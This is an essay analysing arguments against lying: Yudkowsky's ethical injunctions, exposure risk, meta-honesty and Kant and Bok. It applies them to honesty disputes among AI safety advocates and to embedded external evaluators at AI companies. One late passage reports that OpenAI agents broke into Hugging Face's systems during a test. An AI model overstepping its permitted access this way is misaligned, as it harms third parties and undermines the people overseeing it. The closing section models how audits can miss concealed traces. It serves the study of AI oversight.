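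The case for an injunction depends on how often the act is right compared with how often people wrongly think it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that murdering a helper is right in one in 10,000 of the situations where the idea comes up, and that people wrongly conclude it is right in one in 1,000. Even if they never overlook a genuine case, only about one in eleven of those who reach the conclusion is correct. Far more lies are justified. If a lie is right one time in 20, and people wrongly think so in one in 20 of the other cases, about half of those who decide to lie are correct. The case for an injunction against lying is therefore weaker than the case for one against murder.

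Yudkowsky immediately gives a counterexample. During the Second World War, the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid and three others boarded the civilian ferry *Hydro* to sink it because it was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. When a watchman found them, Haukelid told him they were escaping from the Gestapo, and he let them stay. They didn't warn him, and 18 people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he "can't say a word against" the decision. He ends the post doubting that he can endorse injunctions that hold regardless of what a person knows.

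The only injunction Yudkowsky explicitly endorses there is against deceiving oneself, which he considers a much worse black-swan bet than lying to others. A man who finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor can't estimate the danger, because he no longer has an accurate view of the facts. Someone who lies only to others still knows what happened, so he can watch for trouble and confess if it gets too close. Yudkowsky's best reason for the injunction against self-deception therefore doesn't apply to ordinary lies.

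But he clearly means to discourage those too, since he complains that people who urge him to lie for a good cause never mention black-swan bets. Applied to lying, his argument is that the liar's calculation leaves out some of the danger, because lies are black-swan bets, and that people who reason their way towards an act they would normally reject are more often mistaken or self-serving than right. The rule should therefore hold even when the calculation favours lying.

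### A lie that looks worth telling

Suppose a lie gains the liar 10, which he keeps whether or not it comes out, and exposure would cost him 1,000. If p is the chance of exposure, the average result is

10 − 1,000 × p

so the lie pays only if p is below 1 percent. A liar who puts the risk at 0.5 percent expects to come out 5 ahead. If lies like his really come out 3 percent of the time, he loses 20 on average.

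He may not notice his mistake for some time. He has about a 74 percent chance of telling ten such lies without exposure. If he does, he will have gained 100 and have what looks like good evidence of his skill. He can also be wrong about how much exposure would harm him. If he is right about the 0.5 percent but would lose 10,000 if exposed, he loses 40 per lie on average. Einfeld presumably didn't expect to go to prison when he lied about a speeding ticket.

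The exposure claim can be true even of lies that are well worth telling. A liar who thinks his risk is 0.05 percent when it is 0.3 percent underestimates it by the same factor of six, but he still gains 7 on average.

A liar can also lose overall by misjudging only some of his lies. Suppose safe lies have a 0.5 percent chance of exposure and dangerous ones have a 3 percent chance. He tells the lies he thinks are safe, but he is sometimes wrong.

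| Share of the lies he tells that are dangerous | Average result per lie |
|---|---|
| 0% | +5 |
| 10% | +2.5 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 50% | −7.5 |
| 100% | −20 |

If more than a fifth of the lies he tells are dangerous, he would do better never to lie. When safe and dangerous lies come up equally often, he has to tell them apart correctly 80 percent of the time to break even. But if only one in ten possible lies is dangerous, he gains overall even if he tells every one of them.

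A rule against lying generally works better than case-by-case judgement if the lies a person judges worthwhile do more harm than good on average. The average outcome of all possible lies doesn't matter, because the person would not have told most of them.

Whether real lies meet this condition depends on the kind of lie. People who kept diaries of their lies said they would tell most of those lies again, so getting caught can't have hurt them much. Corporate fraud is more dangerous. If a third of frauds come out, a fraud is worthwhile only when the gain is more than a third of the loss from exposure. Most of the people whom American authorities held responsible for false accounts lost their jobs. Risk is therefore a much stronger reason for a rule against false accounts than for a rule against small lies, such as telling the dentist that you floss when you don't.

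A defender of the near-absolute rule could answer that it is worth giving up harmless lies to avoid having to sort them from dangerous ones. In the example, avoiding one dangerous lie makes up for giving up four safe ones. This is a reasonable trade for someone who faces many dangerous temptations or is bad at recognising them, but most people lie about minor things, such as muffins and traffic.

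### Which way people err

An injunction corrects for a bias, so the bias's direction matters. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution has left people with what he calls "corrupted hardware". Revolutionaries may sincerely believe they want power for everyone's benefit and then use it for their own, because ancestors who behaved this way had more children. His remedy is the odd-sounding rule that, for the good of the tribe, one shouldn't cheat to seize power even when it would benefit the tribe. He avoids saying "when it seems like it would" because people would reply that in their case it doesn't just seem that way.

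He still judges rules by their results. He thinks humans who let the end justify the means tend to produce terrible results, so they do better by following a rule against doing so. He calls this "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up".

He also imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate how much their own gains harm others. They would need a rule that the ends *don't prohibit* the means. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

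Some liars may be more like these creatures than like the revolutionaries. The liars in the experiment by Gilovich and colleagues overestimated how many listeners had noticed their lies. Such a person may already pass up lies he would get away with, and a rule against lying would make him even more cautious. The bias about detection may therefore count against Yudkowsky's argument when lies are told face to face, but support it when they leave records. The best evidence about lies that leave records, though, comes from executives whom the authorities had already caught.

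Corrupted hardware can also bias a liar's judgment about whom the lie helps. A man who hides a bad diagnosis from his sister, believing he is protecting her, may mostly be sparing himself a painful conversation. People could make this mistake even if no lie were ever exposed. The risk of making it is therefore a separate argument for the rule, which holds even if the claims about traces and exposure are wrong.

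### Putting the risks into the calculation

Yudkowsky himself raises the most natural objection, that someone who knows about corrupted hardware and black swans can include both in the calculation. In the worked example, a liar who learns that people like him underestimate exposure by a factor of six can multiply his estimates by six. He will then tell only lies whose risk he first estimated at below about 0.17 percent. If the factor is right for each of his lies, he tells only the ones worth their risk and does better than someone who never lies.

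Yudkowsky replies in part that this is just the kind of cleverness he warns people about, but that doesn't show what is wrong with it. His better point is that reasoning about one's own reasoning may also be corrupted. He wouldn't want an AI that had just decided to turn the Earth into paperclips to consider whether the decision was reasonable in light of all the warnings. Whatever had distorted the first decision could distort the second. Similarly, a man who badly wants to tell a lie, and knows he must multiply its risk by six, can talk himself into starting from 0.15 percent instead of 0.5. The corrected figure is then 0.9 percent, which is just low enough.

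A commenter under *Ethical Injunctions* compared this to a drunkard in denial. If you tell him not to sign contracts while drunk, he will sign one and say that he wasn't drunk. He needs a rule that he can apply without judging whether he is drunk, such as always rereading a contract after 24 hours and again after 48, and consulting three relatives. Another commenter pointed out that everyone who has carried out an evil plan for the greater good had also calculated that it was worth doing. If people reach that conclusion about as often for bad plans as for good ones, reaching it is hardly evidence that a plan is good.

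These replies give good reason not to recalculate in the middle of a temptation, but they don't show how strict the rule should be. The drunkard's rule works because he can accept it while he is sober. A sober person could also decide in advance to allow certain lies, if he can still recognise them when he is tempted. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He says that the answer to "Am I still dumber than my ethics?" isn't automatically yes, though one shouldn't wait for a temptation before asking. He also told a commenter that his injunctions don't forbid reconsidering them.

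He also says that his ethical inhibitions have protected him from serious mistakes he didn't know he was making. This may be true, but people are more likely to remember the disasters a rule prevented than the opportunities it made them miss.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is that people who revise their ethics always seem to make them more lenient. If their errors were random, about half of the revisions should be stricter, so a drift towards leniency would suggest that they are finding excuses. But someone who starts from a rule never to lie can only revise it in one direction. People who have decided to be stricter also have little reason to argue with Yudkowsky about it, so he may not hear from them. He is himself an exception, since he says that he made his ethics stricter than those he learned from his parents.

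The objection also depends on the liar knowing how large a correction to make, and he may have no way to learn it. *Deep Honesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that capable people are especially likely to see through a disingenuous public pitch and have almost no reason to tell the speaker, so he loses some of his best potential supporters without noticing. A commenter under the LessWrong post *A Dissent on Honesty* accepts that one can weigh the consequences of lying but thinks many of the long-term ones would be hard to measure. This difficulty is a good reason to distrust both precise estimates of the risk and claims to know that the hidden harms are large.

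So the objection is correct for someone who can estimate the errors in his own judgement, but few people can do that when they want something. Most people would probably do better to adopt a rule beforehand. Whether that rule should be near-absolute or cover only dangerous kinds of lie depends on how each kind of lie has turned out in the past.

### Which rules deserve this protection

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, asked how to choose the rules that people should never think they are clever enough to break. He said a society might want to include "Never question our noble leader" among these rules. He added that many Christians have learned to treat evidence against God's plan as a sign of their own limited understanding.

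Yudkowsky answered that whether a rule should have this protection depends on what has happened when people broke it. If you challenged God's plans and were right 90 percent of the time, but each failure did a hundred times as much harm as a success did good, you would have reason to be cautious. If each success gained 1, ten challenges would gain 9 and lose 100. This is a fair test, and it would exclude the rule about the noble leader unless questioning leaders had usually gone badly for everyone else.

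Nobody has such a record for lies in general. One commenter suggested making one by listing people from before the last century who had a large effect on history and checking which rules had served them well. The commenter started with two philosophers from ancient Greece and got no clear result. Socrates accepted his death sentence and became a martyr, which spread his ideas and counts in favour of dying for a principle. But some decades later Aristotle had to flee Athens, so perhaps Socrates had achieved less than it seemed. Then again, Aristotle achieved nothing noteworthy in the year he had left, so fleeing gained him little.

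Yudkowsky conceded that history is a biased source, because the victors may emphasise the losers' crimes and overlook moral compromises that led to good results. If people remember successful lies as shrewd diplomacy and failed ones as scandals, they will think lying fails more often than it does.

Another commenter worried that if only scrupulous people follow a rule, they may lose to people who don't, and proposed that nobody should adopt an injunction that causes its own defeat. The worry applies to honesty when listeners can't tell honest people from liars. A job applicant who admits to gaps in her experience may lose to one who invents a degree, even if inventing degrees is a bad bet over a whole career.

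### A practical reason for something he already believed

A reader accused Yudkowsky of overreaching for a practical reason not to lie. He replied that honesty is an end in itself, but that people underrate its benefits. Someone then asked whether this sounded like a teleological argument, one that justifies an act by its results.

The second half of his reply is one, but he can consistently hold both views. A person can value his health for its own sake and also think that people underestimate the harm illness does. Valuing honesty for its own sake adds another downside to every lie. If the liar in the worked example would give up 8 to avoid lying, the lie is worth only 2 to him, and he gains from it only if the chance of exposure is below 0.2 percent.

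Two people who agree completely about the risks can therefore disagree about whether to tell a lie. The entanglement argument can't settle which of them is right, because it can't establish how much to value honesty for its own sake.

The charge is stronger as a point about motives. Someone who would oppose lying even if it were safe has a motive to believe that it is dangerous, so Yudkowsky's belief that it is dangerous is weak evidence. His argument could still be sound whatever his motives, but its weakness is that it doesn't estimate how often lies go wrong.

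### Lying to the Gestapo

The worked example assumes that not lying does no harm, which is obviously false when a Gestapo officer asks a woman whether she is hiding anyone. Suppose that telling the truth or refusing to answer would certainly lead him to the people in the house. A lie that succeeds saves them, which we can value at 1,000. A lie that fails makes the outcome worse by 200, because he punishes her more severely for it. The lie is worth telling if its chance of failing is below about 83 percent. If she thinks the risk is 10 percent when it is really 60, she has underestimated it by a factor of six but is still right to lie.

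Corrupted hardware is also a poor reason for her to stay honest, because the lie puts her in danger and protects somebody else. Tom McCabe made a similar point in a comment on *Ethical Injunctions*, writing that he would have set off a bomb in Hitler's car in 1942 even if babies had been around it. He argued that he could hardly be fooling himself for selfish reasons, since the SS might well have tortured him to death. Another commenter replied that McCabe was assuming Hitler's death would have stopped the war or the murder of the Jews. An unselfish person can still be wrong about the facts, but the woman at the door knows who is in her house and what the officer wants.

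Yudkowsky accepts that such cases happen. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* he imagines a philosopher asking someone whether they would kill one innocent person to save five. The person answers that no human could ever be certain enough of the facts. Yudkowsky calls this answer a dodge, because circumstances can force such choices on people.

The exception follows from the reasoning behind the rule. A rule against lying makes sense where the gain is small compared with the possible loss, and where the liar benefits. Neither is true of lying to the murderer at the door. But people may see their own situation as equally extreme when it isn't. Without some safeguard against this, anyone excited enough about their cause will use the exception for emergencies.

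### What meta-honesty changes

In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky accepts the exception openly. He would lie to the Gestapo, so "never say things that are false" can't be his whole rule. He proposes instead that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and that they never lie about when they would lie. They should be willing to publicly defend every exception as a case where even an unusually honest person ought to lie.

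This replaces a near-absolute rule with a test in which the liar has to ask himself whether he would defend lying in this kind of situation to an audience that hasn't heard of his theory. It isn't a return to case-by-case calculation. He would find it harder to cheat by adjusting an estimate, since he can't rely on being the only person who thinks the case is special. The result also doesn't depend on whether he will be caught, so a man who lies to his wife about gambling fails even if she never finds out, and the woman who lies to the Gestapo passes even if her lie fails.

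The rule is now absolute only for questions about honesty itself. Suppose Yudkowsky has told a friend that he wouldn't lie about going to the cinema. If she asks where he was last night and he says he stayed at home, she can rule out the cinema, but not that he was hiding a fugitive. She can judge how far to trust his answers only because he has promised not to lie about when he would lie.

Yudkowsky worries that the change will weaken the rule. He thinks people often ignore any rule that isn't presented as absolute, which is why people say "Don't kill" without exceptions and avoid discussing soldiers. He cites a John M. Ford novel in which a teacher tells his pupil never to kill. After the pupil kills someone, the teacher admits that he had only hoped to make him hesitate. Someone who hears about publicly defensible exceptions may remember only that exceptions exist. Yudkowsky insists that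 meta-honesty isn't an "escape hatch", but concedes that the idea may be too subtle to work.

The post also lists three advantages of never saying anything literally false: other people can believe you more easily, you get into the habit of checking whether what you say is true, and it is good for your soul. Avoiding exposure isn't on the list, and ten years after the entanglement argument, he defended a similar standard of honesty almost entirely on other grounds.

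### Being believed when it matters

One of those grounds is older than *Meta-Honesty*. The day after publishing *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky wrote about the German philosopher Fichte, who is supposed to have said that he wouldn't break his word even to save humanity. Yudkowsky thought this made sense, though others had found it absurd or self-righteous. He reasoned that if people can guess that you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they will ignore you then.

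Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster, and a man warns her that one is coming. If he never lies, and mistakenly raises the alarm only one time in 100 when there is no disaster, his warning should raise her estimate to about 50 percent. If she knows he would also give a false warning half the time when there was no disaster, because he thought it would do some good, her estimate should rise only to about 2 percent.

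This argument applies even to a lie that leaves no traces, because the listener only has to guess what sort of person the speaker is. Yudkowsky compares a Catholic priest with a psychiatrist. A murderer who plans to kill again may confess to a priest because he believes no priest would break the seal of the confessional, and this gives the priest a chance to talk him out of it. He wouldn't confess to a psychiatrist who might make an exception to confidentiality.

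But a priest's promise is credible largely because his church would condemn him if he broke it. An ordinary person has no such institution behind him, and strangers are hardly better than chance at telling when he is lying, so he may be able to keep a reputation for honesty while secretly making exceptions. Yudkowsky doubts that people can easily seem honest without being honest. That is plausible among people who have worked together for years, but much less so in a single conversation. A commenter also suggested that it could help if people thought you cared more about humanity than about your own integrity. They might trust your aims, even if they were less sure that you were telling the truth.

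The argument gives no reason to be honest with the Gestapo, because the person answering the door won't need the officer's trust in future. In a later comment that seems to be his, Yudkowsky says that fooling such people breaks no bond, and he offers a harder case. A German soldier with a troubled conscience asks you to promise silence, then tells you that he suspects there is a Jewish family next door. You try and fail to persuade him not to report them. If you warn the family, you break the promise that made him willing to talk to you. If people like you are known to break such promises, the next soldier won't give anyone the chance to change his mind.

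### Respect for the listener and the burden of proof

For Kant, a lie is wrong even if it works perfectly and nobody ever stops trusting the liar. He held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. Someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it uses the lender in this way, because she can't agree to a plan she doesn't know about. Kant's reason matters most where the entanglement argument is weakest, because a contained lie that carries almost no risk still keeps the listener from deciding on the basis of the facts.

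Kant allowed no exceptions to his rule against lying. In a 1797 essay, he argued that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. Kant replied that truthfulness is a duty to everyone. He added that if your friend had slipped out without your knowing, your lie could send the murderer to him, and you would then share the blame for his death.

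That last point looks like a black-swan argument, and it is a weak one, because an unexpected event could also make telling the truth disastrous. In this case, the truth is much more likely to lead to disaster than the lie. Most people who agree with Kant that lying is disrespectful will think a murderer has lost his claim to that kind of respect.

Bok takes a position between Kant's and a pure calculation of consequences. In *Lying*, she argues for a presumption against lying, so anyone who wants to lie has to justify it, while someone who tells the truth usually doesn't. The would-be liar should first look for an honest alternative. If there is none, he should weigh the moral reasons on each side, and then ask what a public of reasonable people would say, including people who might be told such lies. She thinks liars tend to exaggerate the good they do and overlook the harm because they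 see the lie only from their own side.

This covers much of what Yudkowsky means by corrupted hardware, and Bok's public test, published 40 years before *Meta-Honesty*, is close to his. It also leaves room for the lie at the door. Its main weakness is that a liar can imagine a public that agrees with him. Bok therefore wants him to consult other people where he can, and governments to debate deceptive practices openly before using them. Police forces can do this with unmarked cars, because drivers who can't identify the cars can still know that the police use them and object if they think it unfair.

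## Why the argument is pressed on AI safety organizations

Bok wanted people who were thinking of lying to discuss it openly first. In "Protected From Myself" (2008), Yudkowsky describes proposals that he lie about AI. Some of the people who urged this did so openly, though unintentionally, because they wrote on public mailing lists that anyone could search with Google.

Some wanted him to say that the Singularity, when machines overtake human intelligence, would definitely come sooner than he expected, because that would attract more attention. Others wanted him to hide his uncertainty because rivals claimed to be certain. Occasionally someone suggested telling Christians that AI would create their Heaven, or telling the American government that it would give the United States dominance forever. They argued that with so much at stake, a lie would do far more good than harm.

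Einfeld lied about a single day in the past, and the truth about that day never changed. An organization that lies about the future of AI may change its mind while people still believe the lie, and Yudkowsky's main reply is about what happens then.

### Explaining a change of mind

Yudkowsky once believed that a superintelligence would do what was right, unless there was no such thing as right. He told his supporters this, and also that he was unsure about the nature of morality and didn't know whether the Singularity was five years away or fifty. Later he realised that he had made fundamental mistakes and needed to do more basic research before writing any code. Because he had told people what he really thought, he could list the reasons he had changed his mind, and they could decide again whether to support him. He calls such a list a "diff", a programmer's word for the differences between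 two versions of a file.

A liar who changes his mind cannot give a true list of reasons that would make sense to his listeners, because his real reasons explain how he got from his old private view to his new one, and his listeners never held that old view.

Suppose an institute privately thinks there is a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, but tells its donors 80 percent. Then a promising method stops improving, and the private estimate falls to 10 percent. The odds have fallen from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 2.25.

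| What the institute tells donors | Before | After | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth both times | 20% | 10% | 2.25 |
| A lie, then the lie adjusted for the news | 80% | 64% | 2.25 |
| A lie, then the truth | 80% | 10% | 36 |

An honest institute can describe the method that failed, and a donor who knows the field can judge whether that justifies the new figure. A donor who believed the lie should lower his estimate only from 80 to 64 percent on hearing the same news. To bring him down to 10, the institute has to explain a further 16-fold fall in the odds, the same factor by which it exaggerated them at the start. It can invent more bad news, confess, or announce 64 percent and go on lying. If it goes on lying, a donor may notice that it has just signed a 20-year lease and ask why it did so if it expects human-level AI so soon.

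Yudkowsky thinks people who tell only the optimistic half of the story also get into trouble, because they have "nailed [their supporters'] feet to the floor". An institute that had reported only the evidence for early arrival, all of it true, could add the rest without contradicting itself, but its donors would still want to know why they hadn't heard the rest before.

This is one of the best arguments in the 2008 posts, but it depends on how the private estimate changes. If the method had succeeded and the estimate had risen to 80 percent, the lie would have become true and needed no explanation. The argument also assumes that supporters notice a change and care about it. Yudkowsky admits that fanatical followers will accept almost anything, as the Soviet Union's Western admirers did when its policies suddenly changed. He also admits that someone who practised lying could become good at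 covering such changes. He answers that people get good at whatever they practise, and that those who gave him this advice on public mailing lists were evidently not expert liars.

A commenter thought a lie could even make it easier to change one's mind. Someone who is impressed by a new technique but tells everyone she isn't can abandon the technique later without explaining herself. That seems right for an opinion that nobody else has acted on, but the institute's donors gave it money because of the forecast.

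### What exposes an organization and what protects it

A lone liar has to keep only his own story consistent, but if 12 people speak in public for the institute, there are 66 pairs who might contradict each other. Donors, officials and job applicants may each want to hear something different, and they can compare what the institute told them. Yudkowsky says the most important reason honesty helped him is that an honest person doesn't have to remember which group heard which story or worry about facts reaching the wrong people.

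Staff also leave, and may reveal the institute's private estimate. If 30 people know it and each independently has a 2 percent chance per year of revealing it, the chance that it comes out within five years is 95 percent, compared with 26 percent if only three people know. The model is crude, since loyal staff may all keep quiet, but Dyck and colleagues found that employees play a large part in exposing corporate fraud.

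Lies in this work are also more likely to be exposed for other reasons. AI researchers may know enough to spot a false claim by the institute, as the geologist could with the man's claim about the pebble. Some of them disagree with the institute strongly enough to search its papers for mistakes. The papers and emails will still exist in ten years, when readers may know more.

On the other hand, an AI company can refuse many questions without looking guilty, because it has trade secrets and its research could help criminals. Statements about its intentions are also hard to disprove. If it says it will stop when its models become dangerous, no fact can contradict that statement until the models are dangerous, and then the company can say that circumstances have changed. The Germans kept believing Garbo's false report of a coming attack near Calais for the same reason.

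Events are even less likely to expose an exaggerated forecast. If the institute gives an 80 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and the year passes without it, that would have happened one time in five even if the figure had been right. If the figure was wrong, the institute may have made a mistake. To show that it lied, a critic needs evidence of what its staff believed at the time, such as an email, a former employee's account or the 20-year lease. False claims about test results, accidents or money are riskier, because outsiders can check them against something that has already happened.

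### When the stakes are extreme

The strongest case for lying goes further than the one made by the people who wrote to Yudkowsky. Suppose a few experts know that an AI disaster is close. The true explanation is too technical for the officials who could prevent it, but a simple falsehood would persuade them in time. The experts' reputation won't matter if they fail, because everyone will die, and most people would forgive them if they succeed. The lie is also relatively safe because the officials have to believe it only until they act. Like the woman who lied to the Gestapo, the experts would be lying to save other people's lives.

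But the stakes also make a lie more damaging if it is exposed, because people may stop believing warnings about AI. Honest groups giving the same warning would lose credibility along with the liars. Officials will need advice about AI more than once, and if they discover the lie after the first decision, they may ignore the experts at the second.

The comparison with the woman at the door also fails because she knew who was in her house, whereas the experts are relying on a forecast that other experts dispute. If the forecast is wrong, they need well-informed people to tell them so, and they have misinformed the people best placed to act on a correction. Yudkowsky was wrong about superintelligence when he was young, though he was as sincere then as his advisers were later. He says he found the mistake by following up a small doubt, which he did only because he felt he owed something to people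 who might disagree with him.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky complains that people who propose such lies don't look "twice and then a third time for alternatives". A technical argument usually has a simpler version that is still true. These replies don't rule out a lie when the knowledge is certain, the deadline is short and no honest approach would work. But nobody advising him in 2008 was in that position, since he thought the Singularity might be 50 years away.

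### The 2023 dispute

Fifteen years later the accusation had changed. Critics now accused AI safety advocates of making the danger sound smaller than they believed it was.

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour, writing as "Gabe", published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who privately thought that all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but who considered this politically impossible. These people advocated milder policies and kept quiet about their full view so that officials would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads listeners to believe something false, and lying "for personal gain" when it brings the speaker influence.

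Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe said that many people who privately thought development should stop praised these policies more loudly than they stated that view. As a result, they wrote, people had often told them that theirs was a minority opinion. They singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher whose work had helped shape the policies, for his silence.

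On the narrower definition of a lie, most of this is silence or misleading truth, so the claim that lies spread applies only weakly. Leahy and Gabe were worried about a different kind of spread, in which each person who keeps quiet makes the next person who speaks up look more extreme, and junior staff copy their leaders. This could do a lot of harm even if nobody told a second lie to protect the first.

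The replies were mixed. One that is evidently Christiano's said he had never hidden his views, and often told people that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly. Another commenter objected that Leahy and Gabe had misdescribed what their opponents believed. This commenter gave rough estimates, with a warning that they weren't carefully considered, of the chance of catastrophe under different policies:

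| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None assumed | 35% |
| Pause in scaling up AI models, by executive order in 2024 | 25% |
| Good regulator enforcing something like a scaling policy | 5% |
| Long international halt, including chip production | 3% |

Someone with these beliefs who campaigns for a regulator thinks it would work much better than an ordinary pause, so he isn't hiding a preference for the pause. He might still prefer the international halt, but a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as he doesn't deny wanting $20. The same reader thought Leahy and Gabe had used the word "lie" as a rhetorical trick to make their opponents defend something that sounds indefensible.

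Another reader noted that if he doesn't mention his weekly iron supplement, people will wrongly assume he doesn't take one, yet nobody would call him a liar. Alfour later accepted that some lies are justified, including one to a murderer at the door, but he kept his definition of lying, which is too broad to be useful here. An adviser's estimate of the risk of extinction matters to an official in a way that iron supplements don't. That gives the adviser a reason to volunteer the estimate, but withholding it still isn't lying.

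### What happens when somebody asks

The critics' defence depends on how advocates answer direct questions. One commenter had talked to people working on AI policy while evaluating grants. The commenter thought many of them gave officials a warning they believed, that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, but left out their greater worry, that AI itself might take over. The commenter didn't consider this lying, but would if they understated the takeover risk when asked about it directly, and guessed that many of them would understate it.

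One reply gave the example of a Senate hearing where the chairman asked Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, what risk human-level AI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, and listed regulations that would be useful in either case. The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Someone else thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. The accusation rests on the commenter's guess about what Matheny believed, and a person who takes a risk very seriously may honestly not know how large it is.

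The commenter who had evaluated grants suggested preparing a truthful answer to such questions. This is good advice, because someone who has decided what to say is less likely to improvise a lie.

The commenter also reported hearing second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing for admitting to serious worries about AI takeover. Established advocates also worried that if an inexperienced newcomer presented a policy badly, officials might remember it as a foolish idea when an expert proposed it later. These are real drawbacks, but if everyone avoids candour because of them, officials may hear of the most serious danger only when it is too late to act.

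### Does candour work?

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues that listeners can often tell when an advocate is holding back. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction. He thinks politicians took the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, because such a modest request did not fit with a belief that everyone would die.

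One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares admits that both of them could fit the veto to what they already believed, so it wasn't evidence for either view.

Soares offers the book's reception as better evidence. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would yet do so in public. Soares's friend also pointed out that candour might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

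Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, describes a larger test of advisers' warnings that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction. ControlAI, a campaign group whose strategy he devised, had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction, and 112 of them had supported its call for binding regulation. A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The critic searched for statements by five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another motion about AI had attracted 33 signatures, so the critic thought it might not be hard to get 35.

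Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, directed the accusation of dishonesty back at ControlAI. He said that its earlier campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) had exaggerated the problem, and guessed that the campaign's real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. The exchange shows how easily the broad definition of lying can apply to the people who use it.

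Other assessments of candour also differ. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the group with eight other British campaigns and concludes that funding it is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The comparison covers how quickly the campaigns recruited supporters and with how many staff, but recruiting supporters is still a long way from changing the law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years while warnings of extinction increased. Other events in those years could also have caused the fall, and the article grants that ControlAI won over its parliamentarians by talking about extinction. Starting with a more familiar risk isn't dishonest if the speaker goes on to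 the others.

British lawmakers were evidently more willing to hear about extinction than some advisers expected. That supports candour, but it isn't evidence for the exposure claim. For that, critics would have to show that officials found out advocates had understated their views and trusted them less afterwards. Critics argued that this would happen but gave hardly any examples.

### Watchdogs for allies

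In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, Raemon (2025), a LessWrong moderator, looks at the problem from the donor's side. He wanted a political movement for AI safety that could win elections without losing its honesty. He cites *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* under the heading "Lying and Misleadingness are contagious", but he too means that they spread from person to person. Political allies recommend one another and don't repeat bad news about each other. Anyone who depends on them for information feels pressure to do the same, so negative facts about a candidate don't reach the donors.

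In the trace model's terms, the traces exist but the alliance keeps the check rate low. Raemon proposes that individual watchdogs investigate candidates privately while a campaign is raising money and publish their findings afterwards. He doesn't want them to form an organization, because colleagues would then hesitate to risk each other's reputations. This makes sense if the aim is independent checks, since ten watchdogs who all fear the same employer may be little better than one.

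He also suggests setting up public prediction markets, where people bet on whether a politician will keep a promise, and giving more weight to commitments that are hard to fake. A candidate can easily claim in private to care about AI safety, but one who has said so repeatedly in public will look bad if he changes sides. A commenter doubted that breaking promises hurts politicians much. Raemon agreed that public statements are far from a guarantee, though he thought voters who care about a single issue do sometimes punish a betrayal. Watchdogs would also face threats of libel suits, a problem he hadn't solved.

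### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders check them much more closely. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors.

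Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the usual tests miss problems. Outsiders have typically examined a finished model shortly before its release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn from the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was hoping to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound.

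On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of how the models work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. Outsiders normally can't tell whether a company is keeping something secret for security or to avoid embarrassment. METR can read the material and report which it is, which makes it harder to use confidentiality to hide a lie.

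Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Some evaluators get less access than others. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings.

Suppose a company's false claim about its safety tests has left 20 traces in its internal records. The chance of exposure is about 4 percent if outsiders have a 0.2 percent chance of finding each trace, but 64 percent if evaluators inside the company have a 5 percent chance.

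That assumes they could come across any of the traces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up. If they can examine only a quarter of the company's work, chosen at random, and find each trace there 20 percent of the time, the average chance per trace is still 5 percent. But if all the traces of this lie are in the same part of the company, the chance of exposure is only about 25 percent. If the company chooses which quarter they see, it could be close to zero.

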